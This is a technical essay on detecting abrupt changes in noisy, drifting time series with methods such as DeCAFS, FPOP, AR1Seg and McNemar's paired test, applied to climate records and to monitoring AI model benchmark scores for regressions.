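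This idea, *functional pruning*, is older than DeCAFS. *On Optimal Multiple Changepoint Algorithms for Large Data* (Maidstone, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) applies it to optimal partitioning in an algorithm called FPOP, which assumes independent errors and a constant level between jumps. FPOP stores one parabola for each possible date of the last changepoint, and discards a date when its parabola is not the lowest at any level. Maidstone and colleagues prove that FPOP discards every date that PELT discards, and no later. In simulations with a changepoint every 20 points, PELT rarely discarded dates unless the evidence for a change was strong, while FPOP kept its list of possible dates short throughout.

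On 4,467 series of DNA measurements from tumors, up to 153,662 points long, FPOP was generally faster than PELT. It took about twice as long as binary segmentation, which adds changepoints one at a time and does not always find the best set. For costs that add up over data points, *DUST* (2025) proves that no rule can prune more than functional pruning does, but notes that on some data no rule can discard anything. Computing time then grows with the square of the series length.

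FPOP needs no infimal convolution because it assumes the level stays constant between jumps. DeCAFS does more work at each step but is still fast. Romano and colleagues report a fraction of a second on a laptop for the roughly 4,000 borehole measurements, and about seven minutes for 192,000 measurements of gene activity. A year of daily scores is far less data. DeCAFS is available as a maintained R package, at version 3.3.5 according to R-universe's *DeCAFS* page.

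The lowest point of the last day's curve gives the total cost and the final level. The algorithm then works backward. For each earlier day, it picks the level that minimizes that day's stored curve plus the cost of moving to the level already chosen for the following day. It reports a changepoint wherever two successive levels differ by more than σ_η√β.

That difference is 1.7 points for the monitor, but the rule applies to the fitted levels. With 7 points of noise in each score, an overnight fall of two points barely affects the fit, and the algorithm will normally treat it as a little noise and a little drift rather than as a jump.

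### AR1Seg and LAVA

Some methods before DeCAFS handled part of the problem. *A robust approach for estimating change-points in the mean* (Chakar, Lebarbier and colleagues, 2014) introduced AR1Seg, which allows for AR(1) noise but not for drift. It first estimates φ from the differences between scores one day apart and two days apart. If the level is constant, the variance of the two-day differences is 1 + φ times that of the one-day differences. AR1Seg estimates this ratio from medians, so a few jumps have little effect on it.

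Even when φ is known, the fit of each segment still depends on the level of the one before it. Chakar and colleagues remove this link with an approximation. On the first day after a jump, they measure the previous day's error from the new level instead of the old one. This is equivalent to looking for jumps in the series yₜ − φyₜ₋₁, whose errors are independent, so ordinary algorithms can do this.

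The approximation can make AR1Seg report a single shift as two changepoints on consecutive days. Suppose φ is 0.5 and the level falls from 58 to 46. Before the fall, yₜ − φyₜ₋₁ averages 58 − 29 = 29. On the first day at the new level, the average is 46 − 29 = 17, because half of the previous day's higher level is still subtracted. From the second day on, it is 46 − 23 = 23. The single fall of 12 points therefore appears as a fall of 12 followed by a rise of 6.

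Chakar and colleagues therefore add a step that removes any one-point segment. In simulations with 1,600 points and six changepoints, AR1Seg without this step tended to find about twice the true number, even when it used the true φ. With the step, it found the right number in most settings, but it missed some changepoints when the noise was large and strongly correlated.

Removing the duplicates does not recover all the lost information. In the series yₜ − φyₜ₋₁, a jump appears at full size for one day and then shrinks to 1 − φ of its size, as Fan and colleagues show for their own test. Evidence grows with the square of the size. When φ is 0.5 and the old level is well known, the first day provides four times as much evidence as any later day. When φ is 0.9, it provides as much as a hundred later days together. AR1Seg fits that first day incorrectly, and Romano and colleagues find that it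 loses power as a result, particularly when autocorrelation is high. DeCAFS keeps the exact cost, so it needs no such repair. (Fan and colleagues also keep the exact cost in their test for live data, but they do not model drift.)

LAVA splits the signal into jumps and slow fluctuations but assumes independent noise. Like DeCAFS, it penalizes drift with a sum of squares, but its penalty for a jump is proportional to the jump's size. Three successive falls of four points therefore incur the same penalty as one fall of 12, so LAVA can split a jump into several without increasing the penalty. In simulations by Romano and colleagues, LAVA estimated the level about as well as DeCAFS but often reported far too many changepoints. It was also much slower, averaging 132 seconds for 1,000 points compared with 0.02 seconds for DeCAFS. With a fixed penalty per jump, LAVA would be equivalent to DeCAFS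 with φ set to zero.

### Why the penalty is 2 log n

One argument for the default penalty comes from the Schwarz criterion, also called the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Grantham and colleagues give it as minus twice the log-likelihood plus k log n, where k is the number of parameters estimated from n data points. Each changepoint adds two parameters, a date and a size, so it should lower minus twice the log-likelihood by at least 2 log n. The older Akaike criterion would require a drop of only 4, however long the series.

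Romano and colleagues show that when there are no jumps, fitting the best drift path gives the same cost as treating drift as another source of correlated error. The model is then an ordinary regression with known correlations, so standard results apply. If the assumed parameters are correct, adding a jump at a fixed date to the model reduces the cost by the square of a standard normal variable, which follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

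In a year of daily scores, the reduction at any one date has about a 0.06% chance of exceeding the penalty of 11.8. Adding up this risk over all 364 possible dates, as for the CUSUM threshold, gives at most a 22% chance that a single false jump produces a reduction larger than the penalty at any date. With a penalty of 4, the chance at each date would be 4.6%, and the reduction would exceed the penalty at about 17 of the 364 dates on average, many of them close together.

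The same reasoning explains the factor of 2. With a penalty of C log n, the chance of a false jump at a given date shrinks roughly as 1/n^(C/2), while the number of dates grows as n. The upper limit on the risk of any false jump therefore increases with the length of the series if C is less than 2. At C = 2 the limit decreases, but so slowly that it is still about 18% for 10,000 scores.

These figures assume the parameters are right. If the true variances of the noise and the drift are both 1.5 times the assumed ones, every reduction in cost is 1.5 times as large, so the penalty should be too. Romano and colleagues suggest a slightly higher penalty than the default to allow for such errors, and recommend trying a range of penalties.

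Their own application needed much more than a slight increase in the penalty. They used DeCAFS to find where gene activity in the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* rises or falls, and chose the penalty by checking the results on one strand of the chromosome against predicted gene boundaries. The best penalty was 8 log n for the starts of genes and 5 log n for the ends. Performance was good over a wide range of penalties, so the exact values don't mean much, but they are a reason for a team with known regressions to tune the penalty on those rather than rely on 2 log n.

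### What happens with more data

Statisticians call a method consistent if its chance of getting the right answer approaches 100% as data accumulate. For most changepoint methods, more data means a longer series. But when the level drifts, running the monitor for more years helps little with a jump that has already happened, because the level has since moved away from where it was just after the jump. DeCAFS in effect compares a weighted average of the scores before a date with a weighted average of those after it, giving less weight to scores further from the date. In the hypothetical monitor, the weights shrink by about 7% a day, so a score ten days from the date counts about half as much as one right beside it. CUSUM gives all scores on the same side equal weight.

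This is appropriate if the level follows a random walk. If the level instead fluctuates around a fixed value, distant scores are still informative, and Romano and colleagues warn that DeCAFS can then detect fewer jumps than a method that ignores the fluctuations.

The consistency theorem therefore makes an *in-fill* assumption, meaning that measurements become more and more frequent within a fixed period. The size of the jumps and the total drift over the period also stay fixed, so the drift between consecutive measurements shrinks. The theorem allows a penalty of Cα log n for any C above 2, where α is 1 if the assumed values for noise and drift are correct, and larger if those assumed values are too small. It also requires an upper limit on the number of changepoints.

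Under these conditions, the probability that DeCAFS finds the right number of changepoints approaches 1. If errors are correlated, the probability that it gets every date exactly right also approaches 1, because the errors of successive scores cancel almost completely when measurements are very close together. If errors are independent, the theorem guarantees only that the dates are within (log n)² measurements of the truth. Over a year, that is 35 days for daily scores and 82 hours, or about three and a half days, for hourly scores.

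The hypothetical monitor has independent errors, so the weaker guarantee applies. Even that guarantee holds only in a limit, so it establishes nothing definite about a series of 365 scores. Testing once a day for longer does not bring a team any closer to that limit.

### When is a fall abrupt?

Suppose the pass rate in the hypothetical monitor falls overnight by 12 points, from 58% to 46%. Treating the fall as a jump adds a penalty of 11.8, while treating it as a single drift step adds (12/0.5)², or 576. The larger penalty rules out drift as an explanation for an overnight change in the level.

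Drift can spread the same fall over many days. With k equal daily steps of 12/k points, the penalty is k × (12/k)²/0.5² = 576/k, which is 58 for ten days and 19 for thirty. From 49 days on, it is smaller than the jump's penalty of 11.8, even before considering how well drift fits the scores.

If the level really fell overnight, a gradual path is too low before the date and too high after it. For a straight k-day decline centered on the date, this misfit adds about 0.245k to the total that DeCAFS minimizes. That total, 576/k + 0.245k, is lowest at about 49 days, where it is 24. A curved path that is steepest at the date reduces it to 21, which is still higher than the total for a jump. DeCAFS would therefore normally report a changepoint, although chance errors in the scores around the date could make it fit a gradual decline instead.

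A sudden jump fits less well if the level fell in equal daily steps. Ignoring chance errors, DeCAFS would still include a jump, with some drift on either side, for a decline that took up to about 16 days. For a slower decline, it would use drift alone. With 7 points of noise in each score, the data hardly distinguish a gradual ten-day decline from an overnight fall.

All these results depend on the assumed drift, so the table repeats the calculation for monitors with half and twice as much daily drift. The last column gives the smallest total penalty for explaining a real overnight fall without a jump, including the penalty for the worse fit.

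| Assumed daily drift, σ_η | 12 points as one drift step | Length of a steady decline that costs as much as a jump | Overnight fall explained without a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 2,304 | 195 days | 41 |
| 0.5 points | 576 | 49 days | 21 |
| 1 point | 144 | 12 days | 10 |

With σ_η at 1 point, explaining the fall as drift adds 10 to the total that DeCAFS minimizes, which is less than the penalty of 11.8 for adding a changepoint. DeCAFS would usually report no changepoint, even though the level fell by 12 points overnight. It treats a fall as abrupt if the assumed drift and noise would rarely produce one like it, so two teams with identical scores but different values of σ_η can disagree about whether their model suddenly got worse.

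## Can the data tell drift from persistent noise?

DeCAFS needs values for σ_η, σ_ν and φ before it can detect jumps, and a team usually has to estimate them from the same scores it is testing. The estimates are least reliable when noise is persistent, because errors that fade slowly look much like a drifting level.

### Estimating the parameters from differences

Romano and colleagues estimate all three values from differences between scores k days apart. Over k days the level takes k independent drift steps, whose variances add up to kσ_η². The difference also contains the errors of the two days. Each has a variance of σ_ν²/(1 − φ²), and the correlation between them is φᵏ. Together this gives

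variance of a k-day difference = kσ_η² + 2σ_ν²(1 − φᵏ)/(1 − φ²)

The drift part grows in proportion to k without limit, while the noise part levels off once the two days are far enough apart that their errors are nearly unrelated. Measuring the variance at several values of k, called the lag, should therefore show how much drift and how much noise there is.

A jump affects at most k of the k-day differences, but a large jump could still inflate their ordinary variance. Romano and colleagues therefore use the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the differences from their median. For normally distributed data, 1.48 times the MAD estimates the standard deviation. They calculate this estimate for lags 1 to K, where K is 10 or 15, and choose the parameters that bring the formula closest to the measured variances. To find these parameters, they try many values of φ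 and solve for the best σ_η² and σ_ν² at each.

The MAD is imprecise in short series. For the twenty invented scores, the mean squared one-day difference is 88, close to the 98 that independent sampling noise should produce, but the estimate from the MAD is 220.

*Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* also uses differences, but it removes large jumps, which stand out as outliers. Its estimator is fast and allows each error to depend on several earlier ones. It can handle a steady linear trend, but its model does not include random-walk drift.

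Even a year of data can't give a precise estimate of drift as slow as the hypothetical monitor's. If the independent noise has a standard deviation of 7 points and the daily drift steps have one of 0.5 points, the variance of the differences is 98.25 at lag 1 and 100.5 at lag 10. The drift estimate depends entirely on that small rise. Even if the team knows that φ is zero, has no jumps in its data and uses ordinary variances, which are more precise than the MAD, the fitted σ_η² has a standard deviation of nearly 0.6 around its true value of 0.25.

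In about a third of years, the best fit would therefore have no drift. In nearly one year in five, the fitted daily drift would exceed 0.87 points, enough for DeCAFS to fit a 12-point overnight fall without a jump. Romano and colleagues say better estimators probably exist. Under the same favorable conditions, fitting the full series by maximum likelihood would typically estimate σ_η to within about 30%, because it also uses the longer lags.

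### A near-tie between two explanations

The table compares a pure random walk with AR(1) noise around a constant level. The random walk's steps and the noise's shocks both have variance 1, and φ is 0.98.

| Days between scores | Variance of the difference, random walk | Variance of the difference, AR(1) noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 15 | 15 | 13.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 32.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 43.8 |

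Drift and persistent noise already give similar variances up to lag 15, and fitting can bring them closer. A random walk with a step variance of 0.87, plus a little independent noise, matches the AR(1) values to within about 0.3 at every lag from 1 to 15. Even in a series of 5,000 points, the measured variance at lag 15 varies by about 0.8 by chance, which is more than that difference.

At a lag of 100 days, the predictions of the two explanations differ by more than a factor of two. But a year contains fewer than four non-overlapping 100-day stretches, and differences over long lags are also more likely to include a jump.

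To test their estimator, Romano and colleagues simulated 1,200 series of 5,000 points, without jumps, for each of 800 combinations of φ and relative drift. As drift and φ increased, the estimator tended to underestimate σ_η and overestimate σ_ν. Errors of 0.1 to 0.2 in φ were not uncommon. By comparison, if drift were known to be absent, 5,000 points would normally be enough to estimate a φ of 0.5 to within about 0.01.

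In one of their examples, the true values of σ_η, σ_ν and φ were 4, 2 and 0.14, but the estimates were 0, 4.6 and 0.98. The fitted model therefore had a constant level with very persistent noise, although the true level drifted strongly. If an AI model's scores are low because the level has drifted down, the model has become worse and the scores have no tendency to recover. If the low scores come from noise with φ at 0.98, half of the shortfall should disappear in about 34 days.

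### How much the confusion affects jump detection

In the same example, DeCAFS still located the jumps fairly well. If σ_η is 1 and there is no noise, treating an overnight change of six points as drift adds 36 to the total that DeCAFS minimizes. Treating it as a noise shock also adds 36 if σ_ν is 1 and the level is constant. Treating it as a jump adds less in both cases, so DeCAFS can detect the jump without distinguishing drift from persistent noise.

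Romano and colleagues tested this in four scenarios: no jumps, 19 jumps of various sizes, upward jumps only, and alternating jumps up and down of equal size. They simulated 100 series of 5,000 points for each setting. A reported changepoint counted as correct if it was within two points of a real one. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported changepoints that are correct with the share of real ones that the method finds, and is 1 for a perfect result. If a method reports 25 changepoints and finds 17 of the 19 real ones, its F1 score is 0.77.

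The main methods compared with DeCAFS were FPOP, which assumes independent noise, and AR1Seg, which allows for AR(1) noise but not drift. The first tests had a constant level between jumps, so AR1Seg's assumptions were correct. With jumps of 10 and shocks with a standard deviation of 2, DeCAFS was the most accurate when φ was high. Estimating the parameters made little difference to either DeCAFS or AR1Seg.

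The exception was the scenario without jumps, where AR1Seg did better because its default penalty rarely lets it add a false changepoint.

Romano and colleagues then held φ at 0.85 and increased the drift. All three methods quickly became less accurate, but DeCAFS still performed best. This is unsurprising because only DeCAFS modeled drift.

These tests are a poor guide to small regressions in AI scores. The jumps in the first tests were five times the standard deviation of the shocks, while a six-point fall in the hypothetical monitor is smaller than the standard deviation of one day's noise.

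On gene-activity data from *Bacillus subtilis*, DeCAFS matched the predicted ends of genes clearly better than hmmTiling, an earlier method designed for such data. For the predicted starts, hmmTiling was slightly better when both methods reported many changes, and DeCAFS was better when they reported fewer.

### When neither model is right

Real scores may follow neither a random walk nor AR(1) noise. Romano and colleagues also tried AR(2) noise, in which each error depends on the previous two. All methods became less accurate as the earlier of those two errors mattered more, though DeCAFS held up best. The jumps were ten times the standard deviation of the shocks, so this was a lenient test.

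In another simulation, a regular wave replaced the random walk. The wave had an amplitude of 15, the jumps a size of 5, and the independent noise a standard deviation of 2. Faster waves made jumps harder to find because the level moved further between neighboring points. DeCAFS again beat AR1Seg, mainly because it reported fewer false changepoints.

In about half of the series with slow waves and no jumps, the estimator set σ_η to zero and treated the wave as AR(1) noise. The fitted level could then move only by jumping, and false changepoints became more common. Romano and colleagues note that users who know the noise is independent can prevent this by fixing φ at zero. Model scores may have daily and weekly rhythms, so a team that lets software choose the parameters should check whether it has set the drift to zero.

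### Shifts or memory in the climate record

Climate scientists have argued for decades about whether apparent shifts in their data are real. *An MDL approach to the climate segmentation problem* (2010) warned that positive autocorrelation can easily look like shifts in the mean.

One disputed case is the Pacific decadal oscillation, an index of sea surface temperatures in the North Pacific. It appeared to shift in the 1940s and in the 1970s, and some researchers concluded the ocean switches between two stable states. Others thought the ocean was responding slowly to random weather, which would produce long warm and cold spells without any shift.

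Beaulieu and Killick (2018), in *Distinguishing Trends and Shifts from Memory in Climate Data*, compared the two explanations by fitting eight models, one for each combination of a constant mean or a linear trend, independent or AR(1) noise, and changepoints or none. They chose among the models with the Akaike criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters.

Of eight models compared on annual values of the Pacific index from 1901 to 2016, the best had a constant mean, AR(1) noise and no shifts. It had a 56% probability of being the best of the eight, and a version with a linear trend had the other 44%. When the fit allowed for AR(1) noise, the search found no shifts. The model with shifts and independent noise scored 25 points worse on the criterion, and a gap of more than 10 means essentially no support. The estimated autocorrelation was 0.55, a moderate value, but it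 makes the variance of a long average about 3.4 times what it would be with independent noise.

The noise model also affected the results for global temperature, where the changepoints are dates at which the rate of warming changes. Beaulieu and Killick found one such date with AR(1) noise, in 1962 or 1972 depending on the dataset, whereas the best-known model with independent noise has three, in about 1906, 1945 and 1976. The model with three changes scored best on the criterion for one of the five datasets, but Beaulieu and Killick rejected it because its residuals were still correlated, contrary to its assumption of independence. Under the BIC, a stricter criterion, AR(1) noise scored best for all five.

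They also tested STARS, a method that an earlier study had used to look for shifts in the Pacific index. In simulated series with no shifts, STARS found shifts in 34% of the series with independent noise and 96% of those with AR(1) noise. The first figure should have been about 5%, but was higher because STARS repeats its test many times without correcting for the repetition.

In a study of temperatures in central England, Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2022) judged shifts more plausible than autocorrelation, and their final model had changes in trend with independent errors. They also considered *long memory*, in which correlations fade much more slowly than in AR(1) noise. *Changepoint Detection* (2021), the preprint of that study, notes that long memory and changepoints are easy to confuse because they divide a series' variance between slow and fast fluctuations in similar ways.

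The length of the record also matters. In *Considering long-memory when testing for changepoints in surface temperature*, Beaulieu, Killick and colleagues varied the length of simulated series to find how many observations are needed to distinguish the two. In real data, they found that long memory is common in some parts of the ocean.

The newest dispute is over whether global warming has accelerated since the 1970s. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) found no significant acceleration in four temperature records up to 2023, though one might exist that is not yet detectable. Beaulieu emphasized in Lancaster University's *Global warming is happening, but not statistically ‘surging,’ new study finds* that the analysis showed continued warming.

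*Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (Foster and Rahmstorf, March 2026) repeated the test with data for 2024 added and also found no significant change. It then estimated the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and the Sun, and subtracted them from the temperatures. With this less noisy series, the same test found a change in 2013 or 2014 with more than 99% confidence in all five datasets. Without the data for 2023 and 2024, the result reached 95% confidence in only two of the five.

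Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, calls the methods generally sound but notes that the tests ignore uncertainty in the subtraction. Foster and Rahmstorf say that AR(1) noise does not adequately describe the data. They used a more flexible noise model in a separate test, which also found an acceleration, but kept AR(1) noise for the changepoint test.

*Recent Structural Breaks in Global Temperature Series* (2026) argues that this treatment of autocorrelation could produce false changepoints, but it still found a change around 2013–2014 when it applied a different test to the adjusted temperatures. The noise model is therefore unlikely to explain the result. Lenssen's concern remains, because both analyses depend on the same adjustment.

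Subtracting known influences could also help with AI scores. If the same test also runs on an unchanged copy of the model, any wandering in the copy's scores must come from the test or the way the model is run. Subtracting the copy's scores removes the wandering the two series share but adds the copy's sampling noise.

### Setting the penalty when the model is wrong

The factor α in the penalty Cα log n is how much to raise the penalty when the assumed noise and drift are wrong. It is the largest possible ratio, for any weighted sum of the scores, of its true variance to the variance that the assumed parameters imply. Romano and colleagues prove that if there are no jumps and the errors are normally distributed, any C above 2 makes the probability of a false changepoint approach zero as the series gets longer.

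If errors are independent, it is enough to set α to the larger of two ratios: true to assumed noise variance, and true to assumed drift variance. Suppose the hypothetical monitor's daily drift is 0.5 points but the team assumes 0.25. The true drift variance is then four times the assumed one, so α is 4, which raises the penalty from 11.8 to 47. With an assumed drift of 0.25 points, explaining a 12-point overnight fall without a jump adds 41 to the total, less than the penalty, so DeCAFS would miss the fall.

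A smaller increase would be enough in this case. When DeCAFS tests a date in the middle of a long series, half of the expected variance in the comparison comes from noise and half from drift, so quadrupling the drift variance makes the total only 2.5 times as large. A penalty of about 29 would therefore keep the false-alarm risk at each date at the level the team intended, and DeCAFS would still normally detect the 12-point fall.

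Leaving drift out entirely is much worse. For a year of the monitor's scores, α would be about 280, and a penalty that high would hide any plausible regression. A team whose fitted σ_η is zero should therefore try a small positive value before trusting the changepoints.

In practice nobody knows α, because calculating it requires knowing the true noise and drift. When a team tries a range of penalties instead, Romano and colleagues suggest checking how much each additional changepoint improves the fit. A changepoint that remains when the penalty rises from 12 to 40 has much stronger support than one that disappears at 13. This comparison ranks the candidate changepoints but does not show how often an equally strong one would appear if the model had not changed.

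They also suggest finding the changepoints, re-estimating the parameters with those jumps taken into account, and running the search again. This helps if the first search was right, but otherwise refitting can make the mistake look more convincing. With the twenty invented scores, for example, treating the drop after day 10 as a jump leaves almost no estimated noise.

A team can avoid this problem by calibrating on a period when it knows the model did not change. It runs the complete procedure, including parameter estimation, on scores from that period and raises the penalty until false changepoints are rare. This works even if the noise is not AR(1) and the drift is not a random walk, as long as both behave the same way later. However, it takes a lot of data, because a year without a false changepoint is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run rate of three a year.

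## How small a regression can be detected?

A changepoint test can detect a jump only if the jump is large compared with the error in its estimated size. That error keeps shrinking as scores accumulate before and after the jump, provided the level is otherwise constant. If the level also drifts, the error stops shrinking after a few weeks, and small regressions remain hard to detect however long the monitor runs.

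### The best weights around a date

To test whether a date is a changepoint, DeCAFS compares the lowest cost it can reach with and without a jump there. Romano and colleagues show that the difference is the square of a weighted sum of the scores. The weights add up to zero, so raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the sum, and they are scaled so that the sum has a variance of 1 if there is no jump. Among all weights that meet these two conditions, DeCAFS uses the ones that make the sum respond most strongly to a jump at that date. Without drift or correlated errors, the sum is the CUSUM statistic divided by σ.

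In the hypothetical monitor, the weights shrink by about 7% a day, so the scores from more than 60 days before the date together have only 1.4% of the weight on that side. A single score from 60 days before the date is not much less accurate than a recent one, since drift raises its error variance from 49 to 64. But averaging many old scores removes only their noise, not the error from drift over those 60 days, which they all share. Even if the team knew the exact level 60 days before the date, it could estimate the level on the date only to within 3.9 points, which is less precise than an estimate from the more recent scores alone.

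Comparing the average before a possible jump with the average after it is nearly optimal if the windows have the right width. For the monitor, the best width is 24 days on each side, which gives the estimated jump a standard error of 2.8 points. The standard error rises to 3.4 points with 60 days on each side and 5.6 with half a year. This is why Romano and colleagues find that CUSUM loses power under drift as the segments get longer. With 60-day windows, a team that ignored the drift would calculate a standard error of 1.3 points instead of 3.4. If there was no jump, its 5% test would still report one 46% of the time.

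### The minimum standard error

Suppose errors are independent and there are many scores on both sides of the date. Let P be the variance of the error in the estimated level once the day's score is in. Overnight drift raises this variance to P + σ_η². The next score, which has noise variance σ_ν², lowers it again. After enough days the two effects balance, and P satisfies

P = (P + σ_η²)σ_ν² / (P + σ_η² + σ_ν²)

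Multiplying out gives P² + σ_η²P = σ_η²σ_ν², so

P = ½(σ_η√(σ_η² + 4σ_ν²) − σ_η²)

The newest score has weight K = P/σ_ν² in the estimate, and each earlier score has 1 − K times the weight of the one after it. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) derives the same K from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements. For the monitor, K is 0.069, which gives the 7% a day.

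The same calculation, run backward in time, gives the level just after the date. The estimated jump is the difference between the two levels, and it also includes that night's drift step, which no data can separate from the jump. Its variance is therefore

2P + σ_η² = σ_η√(σ_η² + 4σ_ν²)

This is the smallest variance that any weighted average of the scores can have. For the monitor, it is 0.5 × √(0.25 + 196), or about 7.0, so the standard error is at least 2.65 points.

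Correlated errors change the smallest detectable regression, but not always in the same direction. With the same 7 points of noise, the minimum would rise to 3.2 points if half of each error carried over to the next score. If 90% carried over, it would be only 2.8 points, because the scores just before and after the jump would share most of their error. Romano and colleagues show that the optimal weights on these two scores grow as φ, the fraction carried over, increases.

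### The smallest detectable fall

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a real change of a given size. A two-sided 5% test at a known date detects a jump when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the true jump must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that limit, or 2.80 standard errors in total. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses the same multiplier to judge whether benchmarks are large enough to separate the models they rank.

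The smallest shift the monitor can detect is 2.80 × 2.65 = 7.4 points. A team that tests only for falls could detect one of 6.6 points with a one-sided test. Without drift, the two-sided test could detect a fall of 3.6 points from 60 days of scores on each side, and more data would let it detect smaller falls.

If the team searches the whole year because it doesn't know the date, the squared statistic has to exceed the penalty of 11.8. The limit is therefore √11.8, or 3.43 standard errors, and the smallest fall that the search would detect 80% of the time is about 11.3 points. The 12-point overnight fall from 58% to 46% is close to the smallest that DeCAFS can find reliably in this series. A six-point fall would be detected 62% of the time if the date were known, but only about 12% of the time in the search.

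These figures assume long segments on both sides of the shift. If the team has a long history before a known release but tests only one week after it, the smallest detectable fall is 9.3 points. This drops to 8.0 points after two weeks and 7.5 after a month, so there is little reason to wait longer.

### Why more tasks help so little

Running more tasks each day reduces the noise in each score but not the drift. The table gives the smallest fall, in percentage points, that the monitor would detect with 80% power.

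| Tasks per day | Standard error with drift | Known date | Search over the year | Known date, no drift, 60 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.65 | 7.4 | 11.3 | 3.6 |
| 200 | 1.87 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 1.49 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.86 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.4 |

Ten times as many tasks makes the standard error only 1.8 times smaller, compared with 3.2 times if there were no drift. This is because less noisy scores make it worthwhile to use a shorter stretch of data. With 500 tasks, the weights shrink by about 20% a day instead of 7%, so the team loses much of its earlier averaging over days. As long as daily drift is small compared with the noise, the variance of the estimated jump is close to 2σ_ησ_ν, so halving the standard error takes about 16 times as many tasks. Even with unlimited tasks, the standard error could not fall below the daily drift of 0.5 points.

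Under the same approximation, the smallest detectable fall at a known date depends strongly on the assumed drift. It is 7.4 points when σ_η is 0.5 points, but it would be 10.5 points if σ_η were 1 point and 5.2 points if σ_η were 0.25 points. A year of scores gives only a rough estimate of σ_η, so a monitor's stated power is also rough.

In the earlier example, reusing the same 50 tasks every day cuts the noise from 7 points to 4.2 without any extra runs. The smallest detectable fall at a known date is then 5.8 points. With fresh tasks each day, the team would need almost three times as many to get the same noise.

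### Knowing when the system changed

*Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) reports how the limit for the squared statistic depends on the range of possible dates, based on 100,000 simulated series, when the level is constant apart from a possible jump. The 5% limit is 3.84 for a known date and 8.68 if the change could have come anywhere in the middle 70% of the series. Narrowing the range to the middle tenth lowers the limit to 5.65, so even rough knowledge of the date is useful.

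Searching across many dates raises the risk of a false alarm more under drift, because each test relies on scores from only a few weeks around its date. Tests at dates months apart are then almost independent, so each adds to the risk. With the default penalty, a year of the monitor's scores without a jump has roughly a 9% chance of producing a single false detection. Lowering that chance to 5% would require a limit of about 13.

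A team that records its release dates can limit its tests to those dates. With 12 releases a year, it can keep the total risk of a false alarm below 5% by testing each one at 5%/12, which raises the limit from 1.96 to 2.87 standard errors. The smallest detectable fall is then 9.8 points. With weekly releases it is 11.0 points, hardly better than with a search. The team still needs the search to find changes that a provider makes without announcing them, because a release log misses those.

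### Running an unchanged model through the same tests

Some drift comes from the test, not the system. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines votes by people who compare answers from two models and can reject both as bad. The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of the 18 unchanged models with enough votes. The average increase across all 18 was 1.40 percentage points a month. Someone tracking any one of those 17 models on its own would have concluded that it was getting worse.

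The paper then estimated each month's shift from pairs of other unchanged models and subtracted it. This reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month and left only three models with a significant increase. Since the correction for each model used no votes on that model, this is good evidence that most of the drift was shared by all the models.

A team can apply the same idea to a monitor by subtracting the scores of a *reference model*, a model that doesn't change, from those of the monitored system. Suppose all the hypothetical monitor's drift comes from the test, perhaps because newer tasks are slowly getting harder. Subtraction then removes the drift, and the team can average over long periods again. If the two models get different random tasks, the difference between their daily scores has 9.9 points of noise instead of 7. Even so, the team can detect a fall of 5.1 points with 60 days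 of scores on each side of a known date.

Giving both models the same fresh tasks each day is better. If the reference model is as likely as the monitored model to solve each task, subtracting one score from the other cancels out the difficulty of the day's tasks and leaves only the randomness in the two models' answers. With the same mix of stable and unstable tasks as before, the difference has 6 points of noise. The smallest detectable fall is then 3.1 points, compared with 7.4 points without a reference model, but this takes twice as many runs.

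The benefit depends on how much of the drift the two models share. If the models are tested on different random tasks, subtraction doubles the noise variance. If it also halves the drift variance, the minimum standard error stays at 2.65 points, so the reference model helps only if more than half of the drift variance is shared. Subtraction can't remove drift in the monitored system itself.

A reference model can also reveal sudden changes in the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark, between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. A team that moved its tests to smaller machines could see a large drop in its model's score even if the model hadn't changed. A reference model's score on the same machines should drop too, though perhaps not by the same amount.

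If another language model grades the answers, the grader can change too. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes checking it against a set of items that people graded before monitoring began. The items and their human grades stay fixed, so any change in the grader's scores on them must come from the grader.

### Comparing results task by task

If the old version of a model is still available, the team can run both versions on the same tasks at about the same time. This avoids most of the drift, and comparing the results task by task removes most of the noise from the choice of tasks.

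Suppose a model solves 580 of 1,000 tasks before an update and 560 after it. If 40 tasks newly fail and 20 are newly solved, the other 940 have the same result both times and provide no evidence of a change in either direction. If the update made no difference overall, each of the 60 changed results would be equally likely to go either way. The difference between the two counts would then have a standard deviation of √60, so

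z = (40 − 20)/√60 = 2.6

An unpaired comparison treats 58% and 56% as results from separate sets of tasks, so the standard error of their difference is 2.2 points and z is only 0.9. The two-point fall is therefore fairly strong evidence of a regression when the results are paired by task, but unremarkable when they are not.

If 6% of results change between versions, a two-sided paired test on 1,000 tasks has 80% power to detect a fall of 2.2 points. If 18% change, as in the example of 50 fixed tasks, it has the same power to detect a fall of 3.8 points. Both are well below the 7.4-point fall that the monitor can detect, but running both versions takes as many runs as 40 days of monitoring.

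### Detecting a loss of 0.3 points

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to changes that make models cheaper to run. Many of these changes are forms of *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits and may reduce its accuracy. Others should have no effect in theory, but rounding errors can alter a model's answers even at temperature 0.

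Their test is a one-sided version of the test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If b tasks newly fail and c are newly solved, it calculates the chance of at least b heads in b + c fair coin tosses. In the example of 40 new failures and 20 newly solved tasks, that chance is 0.7%. The calculation is exact, so it also works when few results change.

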